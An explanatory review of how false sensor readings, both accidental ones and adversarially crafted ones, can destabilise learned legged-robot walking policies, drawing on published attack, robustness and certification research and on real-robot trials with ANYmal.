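# Adversarial and natural sensor errors in legged locomotion policies

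## What does a walking robot sense, and what counts as an attack on it?

A legged locomotion policy is a neural network that makes a robot walk. It takes in the latest sensor readings, typically about 50 times a second, and outputs a target angle for every joint. Researchers train these policies by trial and error in simulation and then copy them onto real robots, which now climb stairs, hike mountain paths and explore tunnels. Sensor readings are the network's only information about the world, so a wrong reading leads to a wrong movement, which can make the robot fall if the error is bad enough.

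A blind policy walks using only proprioception, the robot's sense of its own joint angles and speeds, rotation, and the direction of gravity. A perceptive policy also uses exteroception, here the shape of the surrounding ground as depth cameras or LiDAR (laser range scanners) measure it. Both kinds of sensing go wrong by accident, as when a shiny floor scatters a depth sensor's light or a foot slips and throws off the robot's estimate of its own motion. Someone might also cause errors on purpose. Research on deliberate errors comes from machine learning, where small, well-chosen changes to a network's input can change its output drastically. Engineers who took their robots outdoors did most of the work on accidental errors.

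### One control step

Researchers at ETH Zurich have used ANYmal, a four-legged robot of about 50 kg with three motors in each leg, for many experiments in this field. Encoders in its twelve joints measure the joint angles and speeds, and an inertial sensor in the body measures rotation and acceleration. To stay up, a walking robot most needs estimates of how far its body leans and how fast it is moving, but neither kind of sensor gives these directly. A state estimator calculates them by combining the inertial data with the geometry of the legs. It assumes that a planted foot stays still, so that changes in the leg's joint angles show how the body is moving. The estimate drifts when the foot slides.

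A perceptive policy needs a second chain of processing to map the terrain. In *Learning robust perceptive locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild*, Miki, Lee and colleagues (2022) fitted ANYmal with either two LiDAR units or four depth cameras. Software uses the robot's estimated pose to place the measured points in a height map, a grid of ground heights around the robot, and updates the map 20 times a second. The policy runs 50 times a second and samples heights from the newest map. Where the map has a hole, the software fills in a random value. An error in the estimated pose therefore reaches the policy twice, once as a wrong body orientation and once as a wrong map. If the robot's estimated lean is off by 3°, the map places ground one metre away about 5 cm too high or too low.

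The policy's output is a set of target angles, and a simpler controller turns each target into a motor torque. This proportional-derivative (PD) controller behaves like a spring with a damper:

torque = k_p × (target angle − measured angle) − k_d × joint velocity

*PROOF* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a recent perceptive policy for the 15 kg Unitree Go2 quadruped, uses a k_p of 25 and a k_d of 0.5. With these gains, a target 0.2 radians (about 11°) from the current angle of a motionless joint produces a torque of 5 newton-metres. The simulator recomputes the physics four times for each output of the policy. The policy and the PD controller both use the measured joint angle, so a faulty encoder would corrupt the input to both. But if an experimenter falsifies only the policy's input, the PD controller still receives the correct angle.

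Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) attacked two ANYmal policies in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, and their list of inputs is also a list of what can be wrong. One is a near-minimal blind policy. The other is the perceptive policy of Miki and colleagues, which team CERBERUS used when it won the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a US robotics contest in tunnels, caves and underground urban spaces.

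| Input | Where it comes from | Blind | Perceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Velocity command | Operator or navigation software | 3 | 3 |
| Gravity direction | State estimator | 3 | 3 |
| Body velocity (linear and angular) | State estimator, inertial sensor | 6 | 6 |
| Joint positions | Encoders | 12 | 12 |
| Joint velocities | Encoders | 12 | 12 |
| Previous joint targets | The policy's last output | 12 | 12 |
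| Height samples | Height map | – | 208 |
| Joint position history | Encoders, three earlier steps | – | 36 |
| Joint velocity history | Encoders, two earlier steps | – | 24 |
| Older joint targets | The policy's earlier output | – | 12 |
| Gait phase | Internal stepping clock | – | 13 |
| Total | | 48 | 341 |

The blind policy takes 48 numbers as input, of which 33 are measurements, three are commands, and twelve are the policy's own last output. In the perceptive policy, samples of the ground make up 61 per cent of the input. There are 52 samples around each foot, arranged in five rings out to a radius of 48 cm. The body's lean is given by a unit vector that points along gravity, expressed in the robot's own axes. This vector is (0, 0, −1) when the robot is level, and one of its horizontal components is about 0.05 when the robot leans by 3°.

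Other designs change where errors can enter. Wang and colleagues leave out linear velocity, which the real robot cannot measure, and have the network infer it from ten successive frames of 45 numbers each. Their deployed policy takes two small depth images instead of a map. In *Gait-Adaptive Perceptive Humanoid Locomotion with Real-Time Under-Base Terrain Reconstruction*, Song, Zhu and colleagues (2025) compute 425 ground heights for a humanoid with 31 joints, using only the current frame from a downward-facing camera. Old errors therefore don't carry over into the map, and drift in the position estimate cannot distort it, but a network has to estimate the ground hidden by the robot's own legs.

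### How the policy learned to walk

In reinforcement learning, a policy tries actions in a simulator and receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights to make the actions that led to more reward more likely. *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues, 2021) trained a policy for rough terrain in under 20 minutes by simulating 4,096 ANYmals in parallel. The reward increased when the robot followed the commanded velocity and decreased for collisions, high torques and jerky motion. Shi and colleagues trained their blind policy with the open-source code from this work. The weights stay fixed on the real robot, so any tolerance the policy has for bad sensor readings comes from training.

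Policies usually get that tolerance from domain randomization. Rudin and colleagues varied the friction of the ground and shoved the robot every ten seconds, by up to 1 m/s in each horizontal direction. They also added random noise to the robot's readings, of up to 0.01 rad for joint positions, 1.5 rad/s for joint velocities, 0.05 for each component of the gravity vector and 10 cm for ground heights.

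Miki and colleagues used teacher-student training. They first trained a teacher that received the exact terrain, friction and contact forces, none of which a real robot can measure. They then trained a student to copy the teacher's actions from realistic, corrupted inputs. The student has a memory, so it can combine earlier map data with later measurements from the legs.

### A false reading and a push

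Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) defined an observation perturbation in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, and most later work follows their definition. An adversary replaces the true state of the robot and its surroundings, s, with a false version, ν(s). The policy π picks its action from ν(s), but the robot and its surroundings are still in state s when it acts.

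When someone shoves a robot sideways, its sensors correctly report the motion, and the robot should step sideways in response. If a false reading reports the same motion, the robot should do nothing, because the step itself causes the problem. Skill at recovering from pushes therefore does not guarantee that a policy can handle false readings, though papers use "robust" for both. *Robust reinforcement learning* also has an older meaning, tolerance of changed physics such as a heavier body or a slicker floor, and *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) warns against confusing this with tolerance of false observations.

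False readings are dangerous because the policy's response to one reading affects the next. Suppose a level robot receives a gravity vector that indicates a 3° lean to the left. The policy adjusts the legs to tip the body right. Now the robot really does lean right, and the next reading combines that real lean with a new error. In a simplified picture, a constant error is survivable because the feedback drives the *reported* lean to zero, leaving the robot walking with a real lean of 3°. A changing error is worse because it can tip the body one way and then reverse while the body is still moving, so that each correction comes when it does the most harm. The real lean can then exceed 3° even though the error in the reading never does.

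The loop also occurs without an adversary, because a real change in the robot's state can produce false readings. When Miki and colleagues had ANYmal step onto a slippery platform, its feet slid, the pose estimate became inaccurate, and the height map became unstable. Their policy relied on proprioception until the map stabilized.

Zhang and colleagues proved a limit on how much a perturbation can cost. Write V(s) for the total reward a policy can expect from state s, and Ṽ(s) for the total under the strongest permitted adversary. Then

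max [V(s) − Ṽ(s)] ≤ α × max D_TV

where D_TV, a number between 0 and 1, measures how far a false reading shifts the policy's probabilities over actions. The constant α equals 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] times the largest single-step reward, and γ is the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The idea behind it is sound and useful: a false reading hurts only to the extent that it changes the action. As a guarantee for a walking robot it is close to empty. With γ = 0.99, the value in Wang and colleagues' training, α comes to about 19,800 times the largest single-step reward, while the whole discounted total cannot exceed 100 times that reward. The inequality rules nothing out unless false readings shift the action probabilities by about one per cent or less.

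### The perturbation budget

An adversary allowed to write any numbers into the policy's input will topple any robot, so we learn little from such an attack. Zhang and colleagues therefore restrict the false state ν(s) to a permitted set B(s) near the true state. For a robot that acts over time, we also need to limit how large the error can be, how fast it can change and how often it can act.

Shi and colleagues compared the state estimator's orientation with motion capture, an external camera system that served as ground truth, while ANYmal walked on a flat indoor floor. They found peak errors of almost 3°, so they allowed their adversary to add errors of up to 3° in roll, pitch and yaw. They did not attack the joint encoders, because modern ones have negligible error, or the 208 height samples, which their method might not have handled well. The adversary could also alter the velocity commands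 by up to 0.5 m/s and 0.5 rad/s, so a fall in those experiments may not be due to sensor error alone.

The error could change by at most a tenth of its maximum per control step, or 0.3° every 0.02 seconds, so it needed at least 0.2 seconds to grow from zero to full size. Without a limit like this, adversaries trained by reinforcement learning tend to flip between the two extremes, which real estimation errors seldom do.

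Two budgets with the same maximum error can differ greatly in how often the error may act, but this gets less attention. The adversary in Shi and colleagues' attack on the perceptive policy acted at every control step. Wang and colleagues instead corrupt depth images in bursts during training. Each camera update has a 1 per cent chance of starting a burst, which lasts between 0.1 and 5 seconds. If burst lengths are spread evenly over that range, the camera is useless for about a third of the time on the terrains where bursts occur.

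Even inside these limits, many combinations of numbers could never come from a working robot. Joint velocity is the rate at which joint position changes, so the velocity error should match the rate at which the position error changes. In the training noise of Rudin and colleagues, the position error can change by at most 0.02 rad from one step to the next, which corresponds to 1 rad/s, yet the separate velocity error goes up to 1.5 rad/s. Noise on the gravity vector can also produce impossible readings. For a level robot, increasing the size of each component by 0.05 makes the vector about 5 per cent too long, as if gravity had grown stronger. An error in roll and pitch avoids this because it rotates the vector, which keeps its length at one.

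It is harder to keep different sensors consistent with each other. An orientation error that grows at 0.3° per step implies a rotation of 0.26 rad/s that the gyroscope did not measure. That is only slightly more than the 0.2 rad/s of noise on angular velocity in Rudin and colleagues' training, so the error would be hard to catch with a simple cross-check. To be fully consistent, a 3° error would also have to tilt the height map.

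Whether sensor errors must be consistent with one another depends on their source. A fault in a physical sensor, or in the estimator behind it, affects every value computed from its output, but someone with access to the robot's internal messages could set any of their values to anything. Inconsistency does little harm in random training noise, which is meant only to keep the network from relying too heavily on any one number. It is a serious objection to a claim that a robot would fall in real use, because the fall may depend on readings that would never occur there.

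### Noise, natural failure and the worst case

Random noise is the mildest kind of sensor error because each error is independent of the last. Rudin and colleagues add noise of up to 0.05 to the gravity vector, which corresponds to a lean of 2.9°, nearly the whole of the 3° budget above. But they draw it afresh for each observation, and the inertia of a heavy body roughly averages it over half a second, leaving about a third of a degree. A persistent error of the same size would not shrink. Tests with random noise measure how often a policy fails in ordinary conditions with ordinary sensors. Shi and colleagues ran four standard push tests on the blind policy, with forces of up to 100 newtons, and saw no fall in 1,000 trials. By the usual statistics, that puts the fall rate below about 0.3 per cent for pushes drawn in that way. A learned adversary with the same force limit then made the robot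 fall every time. These tests used pushes rather than false readings, but in both cases random sampling hardly ever produces a well-timed sequence that would make the robot fall.

Unlike random noise, natural failures make dozens of neighbouring samples wrong in the same direction for as long as the robot stays in that place. Miki and colleagues found that a reflective metal floor appeared as a trench in the height map, snow left the map empty, and overhanging branches appeared as tall obstacles. They therefore trained the student with errors at three scales (single points, whole feet and entire episodes). The map was good in 60 per cent of training episodes, had large offsets in 30 per cent and contained almost no information in 10 per cent. Wang and colleagues argue that severe failure is a different condition from noise, and that the controller should stop using the camera when it happens.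 Testing against natural failures shows whether a robot can cope with the places it will work in, but it covers only places that somebody has visited or thought to simulate.

A worst-case search looks for any error within the budget that makes the robot fall. One reproducible fall proves that such an error exists and gives the engineer a specific weakness to repair, but it doesn't show how likely that fall is. A search that finds nothing doesn't prove that no such error exists, since a better adversary might succeed. Shi and colleagues say their method cannot guarantee finding every weakness.

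The perceptive policy of Miki and colleagues took ANYmal along a 2.2 km mountain trail and four robots over more than 1,700 metres of the DARPA courses, without a fall in either case. Under the adversary of Shi and colleagues, the same policy lost its balance on flat ground. Shi and colleagues conclude that the risk of meeting such a failure in operation is "non-negligible". Their motion-capture data support the size of the error but provide little evidence about its timing, which came from an adversary that received the robot's state at every step. Nobody has measured how often a drifting estimator would produce the same sequence by chance.

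## How are the most damaging sensor errors found?

A thousand random push tests never toppled ANYmal, and then a learned adversary toppled it every time. A much simpler machine shows how random tests can miss so much. The example is only an illustration, with invented numbers. Picture a weight on a half-metre rod that a motor at the base keeps upright. Its true lean is θ and its sensor is wrong by δ, so the controller reads θ + δ. With θ' for the speed of the lean and θ'' for its acceleration, the rod moves according to

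θ'' = 19.6θ − 40(θ + δ) − 2θ'

The first term is gravity, which tips the rod harder the further it leans. The second is the controller's push against the measured lean, and the third is damping. With no sensor error, a nudged rod sways back and forth about once every 1.4 seconds until it comes to rest upright.

If the sensor error can be as large as 3°, a constant 3° error makes the rod settle at a lean of about 5.9° in the opposite direction, where the controller reads 2.9° and its push balances gravity. A sine wave that moves between +3° and −3° at 4.5 radians per second makes the rod swing about 13° to each side. The wave repeats every 1.4 seconds, so each push arrives in step with the rod's own sway, as when someone pushes a child on a swing. At 9 radians per second, the same 3° wave makes the rod swing only about 2°. If the motor is too weak to recover from leans beyond 10°, the rod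 stays up under the constant error but falls under the slower wave. That wave never changes faster than 13.5° per second, which is within the rate limit that Shi and colleagues set for ANYmal (0.3° per step, or 15° per second).

Random noise tilts the rod far less than the sine wave does. If the error takes a fresh random value between −3° and 3° every 0.02 seconds, the rod typically leans by 1.1°, and its largest lean in a minute is about 3°. To match the sine wave, the noise would have to be mostly positive for about 35 draws, then mostly negative for the next 35, and so on. The sine wave pushes the rod past 10° within three seconds, but with random noise the chance of finding it at 13° at any given moment is below one in 10³⁰.

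### The adversary's problem

We can work out the worst timing for a rod by hand, but a walking robot requires a general method. Most such methods build on the model that Zhang and colleagues call a state-adversarial Markov decision process. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the standard model of reinforcement learning, the current state and the chosen action determine the reward and the probabilities of the next state. In the adversarial version, the policy chooses its action based on a false state ŝ in the permitted set B(s), while the reward and the next state still depend on the true state s.

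A finished policy no longer changes, so from the adversary's side it is a fixed part of the surroundings, like gravity. The adversary observes a true state, "acts" by choosing a false one, and receives the robot's reward with the sign reversed. Those are the ingredients of an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem. Zhang and colleagues proved that its best solution is also the most damaging adversary against that policy, and that this adversary never needs to choose at random. The robot's expected total reward under it, Ṽ(s), satisfies

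Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of the average of [R + γ Ṽ(s')]

where γ is the discount factor, R is the next reward and s' is the next true state. Both R and s' depend on the action that the policy takes when it reads ŝ. Because of the term Ṽ(s'), the adversary may prefer an error that costs the robot little now but leaves it in a position where the next errors do more harm.

The most damaging rule for the rod is to report it 3° further left than it is while it swings right, and 3° further right while it swings left. The controller then always pushes in the direction of motion, and the swing grows to about 17°, the most that any error within 3° can produce from rest. This rule breaks the rate limit because the error jumps by 6° at the end of each swing.

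A well-trained neural network can't fully protect a robot from this kind of attack. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* demonstrates this on a small grid with a target and some traps, using a simple table of moves instead of a network. The table leads the agent straight to the target. But an adversary that can only report a neighbouring square in place of the true one repeatedly steers the agent into a trap. The attack works because the plan itself depends on the reported position being correct.

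The bound that Zhang and colleagues give on lost reward, α × max D_TV, comes from the same model. A policy that receives false readings behaves exactly like some other policy that receives true ones, so they could apply an existing theorem about how far the total rewards of two policies can differ when their action probabilities are close. The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that the adversary follows a fixed rule based only on the current true state. With a rate limit, the permitted errors also depend on the last error, so we'd have to count that error as part of the state. If the policy has a memory, like the student of Miki and colleagues, we'd have to count the memory as part of the state too.

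The bound also requires a policy that acts partly at random. If a policy always gives the same output for the same reading, even a tiny change in that output raises D_TV to its maximum of 1. Zhang and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise to the actions. But the bound becomes informative only when D_TV is below about one per cent, so a false reading may shift the action by no more than about 2.5 per cent of the noise's standard deviation.

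The paper also gives a three-state example that shows how much reward a policy loses by being insensitive to its readings. The best policy without an adversary earns 100 from every state, but it earns nothing if an adversary can report any state as any other. A policy that ignores its readings and chooses its actions by coin toss earns 50 with or without the adversary.

### Following the gradient

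Finding the most damaging errors over a whole run takes many simulated runs. Gradient attacks avoid these simulations by considering only the current step and using the policy's weights to choose the error. They rely on backpropagation, the algorithm used in training to calculate how a slight change in each weight would change the output, which can also calculate the effect of a slight change in each input.

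*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) used this to fool image classifiers with what it named the fast gradient sign method:

false input = true input + ε × sign(∇J)

J is a number that grows as the output gets worse. Its gradient ∇J is a list with one slope for each input, and "sign" reduces each slope to +1 or −1. Every input therefore moves by the full budget ε in whichever direction raises J. In an attack on a walking policy, J can measure how far the joint targets move from those the true reading would produce.

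Small changes add up when they all push the same way. Suppose, for simplicity, that changing any one of a blind policy's 48 inputs by one unit moves a joint target by 0.1 radians. Changing every input by ε, each in whichever direction raises the target, moves it by 4.8ε radians. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the target typically moves by about 0.7ε radians. The ratio between the two movements grows with the square root of the number of inputs, from about 7 here to about 18 for the perceptive policy's 341 inputs.

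A real network's slopes change as its inputs move, so one large step can overshoot. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the sign method was meant to be fast rather than optimal, and that several smaller steps had given better results. The usual version with small steps is projected gradient descent. *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2022) sets it out for a policy:

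1. Start from a random false reading within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient of a loss calculated from the policy's action probabilities.
3. Move every input by a small amount in the direction that the sign of its slope indicates.
4. Bring any input that has left the budget back to its edge.
5. Repeat from step 2 a fixed number of times.

If J measures the difference between two outputs, it is zero at the true reading, which is its lowest possible value. The gradient there is also zero, so the attack starts from a random point nearby to have a direction to follow.

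Taking more steps doesn't always make an attack stronger. In *Rethinking Adversarial Attacks in Reinforcement Learning from Policy Distribution Perspective*, Duan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) attacked policies that drive a simulated car. On a task where the car follows a circle, the average reward fell from 42.1 without an attack to 40.9 under both the single-step method and projected gradient descent with 100 steps. They attribute the small drop to the loss, which used one randomly sampled action, although a policy with continuous actions can often do nearly as well with a neighbouring one. Their own attack instead reduces the overlap between the policy's whole range of likely actions before and after the error. It cut the reward to 33.5, about four-fifths of the reward without an attack, so the choice of J mattered more here than the number of steps.

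### Big changes in action, small losses

On the rod, errors of +3° and −3° change the controller's push by the same amount, so an attack that looks for the largest change in action could pick either one. If it picks by coin toss at every control step, the rod typically leans by 1.9°, about a third of the lean from a constant error. The rod stays up even though the action changes as much as the budget allows at every step.

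Zhang and colleagues saw something similar on Walker2d, a simulated two-legged body that moves in a vertical plane. The policy earned a reward of 4,620 when undisturbed. An attack that maximized the change in action at each step reduced this to 4,469, about as much as random noise did (4,480). Their Robust Sarsa attack reduced it to 914 under the same limit on the size of the errors.

Robust Sarsa first learns from runs of the policy to predict the total reward that would follow any action in any state. It then uses gradients to find the permitted sensor reading that leads the policy to the action with the lowest predicted reward. Zhang and colleagues also train the predictor not to change sharply with tiny changes in action, since sharp changes would send the search in useless directions. The attack therefore accounts for an action's later consequences, but its predictions assume that no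 further sensor errors will occur.

On a simulated humanoid, maximizing the change in action worked nearly as well as Robust Sarsa. It cut the reward from 5,271 to 1,140, while Robust Sarsa cut it to 1,036. The theoretical bound sets no minimum on how much a large change in action must reduce the reward, so it allows for both large and small reductions. For example, a leg in mid-air may have time to correct a bad target, but the same error in a leg carrying the robot's weight could start a fall.

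*Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) calls attacks "myopic" if they treat every step separately. In the paper's illustration, a myopic attack only keeps the agent from its best immediate move, while the strongest adversary leads the agent into a trap over several moves.

### Learned adversaries

The adversary can learn to plan ahead by trial and error, just as the policy learned to walk. *Learned Optimal Adversary* trains a second neural network that receives the true state and outputs a change to each of the policy's inputs. The program clips these changes to the budget, the policy acts on the altered reading, and the simulator moves forward one step. The adversary's reward is the negative of the policy's. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the adversary's weights after each batch of steps, while the policy's weights stay fixed. The method has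 to run the policy but doesn't need its gradients.

Sun and colleagues compared this attack with simpler ones and with their own on four simulated bodies. Lower rewards mean a stronger attack.

| Body | Inputs | No attack | Random noise | Largest action change | Robust Sarsa | Learned adversary | Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 11 | 3,167 | 2,101 | 1,410 | 794 | 636 | 160 |
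| Walker (two legs) | 17 | 4,472 | 3,007 | 2,869 | 1,336 | 1,086 | 804 |
| HalfCheetah (two legs) | 17 | 7,117 | 5,486 | 1,836 | 489 | −660 | −356 |
| Ant (four legs) | 111 | 5,687 | 5,261 | 1,759 | 268 | −872 | −2,580 |

Random noise reduced the four-legged Ant's reward by less than a tenth. The learned adversary made it run backwards, which made its reward negative. The Walker here is a different trained policy from the one above and lost much more reward to random noise, so results for one policy don't reliably apply to another with the same body.

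We should be careful about applying these numbers to real robots. The budgets are measured in rescaled input units rather than degrees, and they have no rate limit. The score measures lost reward, which a robot can lose without falling, for example by running the wrong way. To find falls, one has to reward the adversary for causing them or for making the robot unstable. The adversary that Shi and colleagues used against ANYmal was also learned, and it had tighter limits.

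The search becomes harder as the number of inputs grows, because the adversary must choose a change for each one. Sun and colleagues split the search between a "director", which learns by trial and error which way to push the policy's action, and an "actor", which uses the policy's weights to find a false reading that pushes the action that way. If an adversary could alter all 341 inputs of the perceptive ANYmal policy, the director would still need to choose only 12 numbers, one per joint. This smaller search may explain why their attack does so much better on Ant, which has the most inputs in the table.

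*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer variant that uses gradients to choose the direction of each input's error and reinforcement learning to decide which inputs matter most. An input marked as critical gets a share β of the maximum error, and every other input gets 1 − β. Zhang, Duan and colleagues report greater losses of reward and speed, and more falls, than with earlier attacks. However, the formula for β doesn't seem to do quite what they intend. They describe β as approaching 1 when the critical inputs dominate, but the printed formula only gives values between 0.50 and 0.73. With that formula, the attack would never apply the maximum error to any input.

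### Attacks without the weights

An engineer testing their own company's robot has the policy's weights and a simulator, and can use any of these methods, but an outsider may have neither. The learned adversary doesn't need the weights, but training it on a physical robot would mean letting the robot fail repeatedly, so in practice the training needs a simulator that runs the same policy.

An attacker without access to the policy's weights can record what the policy does, train an imitation of it, and use the imitation's gradients to compute sensor errors. Errors that disrupt the imitation may also disrupt the original. *Learned Optimal Adversary* tests this method with imitations trained on 100 recorded runs. On Ant, errors computed from the imitation cut the reward to 3,668, while the same attack with the real weights cut it to 1,759. On Walker and HalfCheetah, the two attacks were about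 equally damaging.

*Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also finds that the fast gradient sign method is much weaker when it has to rely on a substitute policy, especially on simulated humanoid, pendulum and walker tasks. The paper attributes this to the errors fitting the substitute too closely. Its own attack performed well with and without access to the target policy's weights.

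*SEBA* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) is one of two recent methods that try to reduce the number of trials on the real system. It attacks policies that work from camera images. It trains a model to predict how the surroundings respond, so the adversary can do much of its training there. A second network learns to estimate the reward under attack, and a third produces image changes too slight for a person to notice. Attacking camera images is closer to what a robot with depth cameras would face, though the tests used simulated bodies and Atari games.

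*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses recorded demonstrations of safe behaviour to infer which states the controller is supposed to avoid, build a substitute policy, and learn how the system moves. In 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget, the attack beat every other method with the same access. In seven of those 12, it also beat attacks that could use the victim's own estimates of reward and safety cost. Keeping the weights secret is therefore weak protection if a developer also publishes demonstration data.

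| Attack | Needs the weights? | What else it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | No | Nothing |
| Fast gradient sign, projected gradient descent | Yes | The current reading |
| Robust Sarsa | Yes | Runs of the policy, with rewards |
| Learned adversary | No | Many runs, with true states and rewards |
| Sun and colleagues | Yes | Many runs, with true states and rewards |
| Gradients from an imitation | No | Recorded readings and actions |
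| Huang and colleagues | No | Trials on the target, reduced by a learned model |
| Fan and colleagues | No | Recorded demonstrations |

### When the search finds nothing

A policy may survive an attack because it is robust or because the attack is weak. To reduce the risk of relying on a weak attack, *Learned Optimal Adversary* trains 100 to 200 adversaries with different settings against each policy and reports only the most damaging. An Ant policy that had trained against adversaries kept a reward of 3,765 out of 5,359 under this procedure, but Sun and colleagues later attacked the same kind of policy within the same budget and cut its reward to 220.

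The attack by Sun and colleagues isn't always the strongest either. On HalfCheetah the older learned adversary did more damage, as the table of rewards shows. Both methods are proven optimal only when the adversary's problem is solved perfectly, and a neural network trained for a limited time finds only an approximate solution. The result doesn't show how much more damage an ideal adversary would do. On the Atari game Pong, the older method lowered the score only from 21 to 20, while the method of Sun and colleagues lowered it to −21, the lowest possible, with the same number of training steps. A policy that withstands every attack tried on it may therefore still fail under a stronger one.

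A proof has to cover every permitted error. Zhang and colleagues do this for a single decision by calculating a range that is certain to contain every output the network could produce when errors stay within the budget. If every output in that range leads to the same move, no attack within the budget can change it. For a specially trained Pong player, they could guarantee every move, and therefore the score, when each pixel's brightness changed by up to 1/255 of its range. They could guarantee 47.5 per cent of a specially trained player's moves in RoadRunner, another Atari game, and none of the moves of ordinarily trained players. A walking policy outputs continuous joint targets, so this calculation can only bound how far errors could move the targets. A guarantee against falling would also require following every possible consequence through the feet's contacts with the ground. Zhang and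 colleagues consider even a guarantee on total reward impossible for most reinforcement-learning tasks, because the dynamics are too complex.

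## How small an orientation or joint error makes a robot fall?

A 3° error in the orientation reading unbalanced a real ANYmal, but only in combination with changes to its velocity commands. Shi and colleagues reported this in July 2024 at the *Robotics: Science and Systems* conference. By their account, nobody had tested a quadruped's walking controller against a learned sequence of errors before. The closest earlier work had used an evolutionary algorithm to find damaging joint torques for a simplified body, only in simulation.

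### Rewarding the adversary for a fall

The adversary that Shi and colleagues used against ANYmal's perceptive policy is a neural network with three hidden layers. It receives the same inputs as the policy. In training, it earns this reward for each control step:

reward = −1 + c₁ g_z + c₂ (ω_x² + ω_y²) + c₃ Σ max(0, |τ_j| / τ_max,j − 1)

The −1 is a penalty for each step before the robot fails, so the adversary does best by causing a failure quickly. A failure is a fall or a collision of the robot's body. The other terms reward progress towards one, which gives the adversary useful feedback long before its first successful attack. The vertical part of the gravity vector, g_z, is −1 when the robot stands level and rises as it tips over. The body rolls and pitches at speeds ω_x and ω_y, and the sum grows when the torque τ_j in any joint exceeds its limit τ_max,j. To make the robot fall, Shi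 and colleagues set the three weights to 0.1, 0.05 and 5. A body rolling at 2 rad/s then adds 0.2 to the reward, and a joint 10 per cent over its torque limit adds 0.5.

They also trained adversaries with parts of this reward missing, and one with a zero-sum reward, the negative of the walking policy's reward.

| Adversary's reward | Training iterations until it settled | Did the robot fall? |
|---|---|---|
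| Complete | 240 | Yes |
| No terms for tilting and shaking | 650 | Yes |
| No term for torque | 720 | Yes |
| No charge for each step without a failure | 280 | No |
| Zero-sum | 320 | No |

The terms for tilting, shaking and torque only speed up the adversary's search, but the penalty for each step is essential. The zero-sum adversary failed because the walking policy loses reward for missing the commanded speed, for high torques and for other faults of style. A robot that keeps stumbling can therefore earn less than zero, while a fall ends the run and the robot earns zero from then on. The adversary gains more by keeping the robot on its feet.

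A zero-sum reward can still train an adversary to cause falls if the robot gets a positive reward even when it walks badly. Zhang, Duan and colleagues rewarded their simulated ANYmal for forward speed, minus a small penalty for torque. At its usual 3.7 m/s, the robot received about 1 per step, and it lost all of that by falling. This is probably why their zero-sum adversary caused falls.

### Keeping the errors smooth

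To keep the adversary from flipping between extreme errors, Shi and colleagues subtract a penalty during training, equal to a constant λ times the product of one number for each layer of the adversary's network:

penalty = λ × ‖θ₁‖ × ‖θ₂‖ × ...

‖θ₁‖ is the largest sum of absolute incoming weights for any neuron in the first layer. If each input to the layer changes by at most d, each output changes by at most d times this sum. The activation functions between layers never magnify a difference, so the product of the layers' largest sums limits how much the whole network can magnify a change. For example, if three layers have sums of 2, 3 and 0.5, the product is 3, so a change of 0.01 in the robot's state can change the adversary's output by at most 0.03.

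A low product makes the errors change gradually as long as the robot's state does. It doesn't limit how much the errors can change per second, so the adversary could still change them quickly once the robot was shaking hard. The separate limit on the rate of change prevents that.

| What the adversary alters | Largest alteration | Largest change per 0.02 s |
|---|---|---|
| Roll, pitch and yaw readings | 3° | 0.3° |
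| Forward and sideways commands | 0.5 m/s | 0.05 m/s |
| Turning command | 0.5 rad/s | 0.05 rad/s |
| Forces on the feet | 15 N | 1.5 N |

The 3° limit applies to each axis separately. If roll and pitch are both wrong by 3°, the robot's reported lean is wrong by about 4.2°. A yaw error does not change the measured direction of gravity, so roll and pitch errors presumably cause most of the harm. The foot forces imitate stumbles and slips. A force of 15 N is only about 3 per cent of the weight of a 50 kg robot.

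### The trials at 2° and 3°

For the test on the real ANYmal, Shi and colleagues left out the foot forces, which they could not reproduce accurately outside simulation. They trained an adversary in simulation to alter the orientation readings and the commands, then ran it on the robot on flat ground. With orientation errors of up to 3°, the simulated robot and the real one both lost their balance. To protect the hardware, they stopped the attack on the real robot just before it fell. They then scaled down the orientation errors to at most 2°, and both robots stayed up.

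The trial at 3° proves that errors of that size can make the robot fall under this policy when an adversary also tampers with its commands. The trial at 2° doesn't rule out a fall, because the robot faced only a weakened version of an attack that the adversary had learned with larger errors. An adversary trained with a 2° limit might have found a different sequence that worked.

Shi and colleagues also trained adversaries for every combination of orientation errors, commands and foot forces. Within the budget, none of the three made the robot fall by itself, but any two together did. So orientation error alone is not known to make this policy fall at 3°. The most relevant pair for accidents in the field is orientation errors with foot forces, because a slipping foot can produce both at once. On the real robot, they instead tested orientation errors with commands, which are less likely to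 combine by accident because an operator would have to move the joystick the wrong way at the wrong moments.

In the motion-capture measurements on a flat floor, the estimator's error approached 3° only at its peaks, whereas the adversary could hold it there indefinitely. However, Shi and colleagues expect much larger errors on uneven or slippery ground and when something disturbs the robot. When they later attacked a version of the policy that had trained against an adversary, they allowed errors of up to 5°, which they considered a realistic limit.

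The perceptive policy's height map stayed correct throughout these trials, so we can't tell from them whether tilting the map as well would make a fall more or less likely. We also can't tell whether vision makes a robot more fragile, because Shi and colleagues attacked their blind policy with pushes to the body, not false readings.

### Stairs, joysticks and later attacks

In simulations by Shi and colleagues, the adversary first turned the robot towards the edge of some stairs and then made it fall there. On flat ground, it attacked immediately without turning the robot first. With different weights in its reward, an adversary that altered only readings and commands learned to make the robot's body hit a front leg or to overload a knee motor, either of which can damage the robot without a fall.

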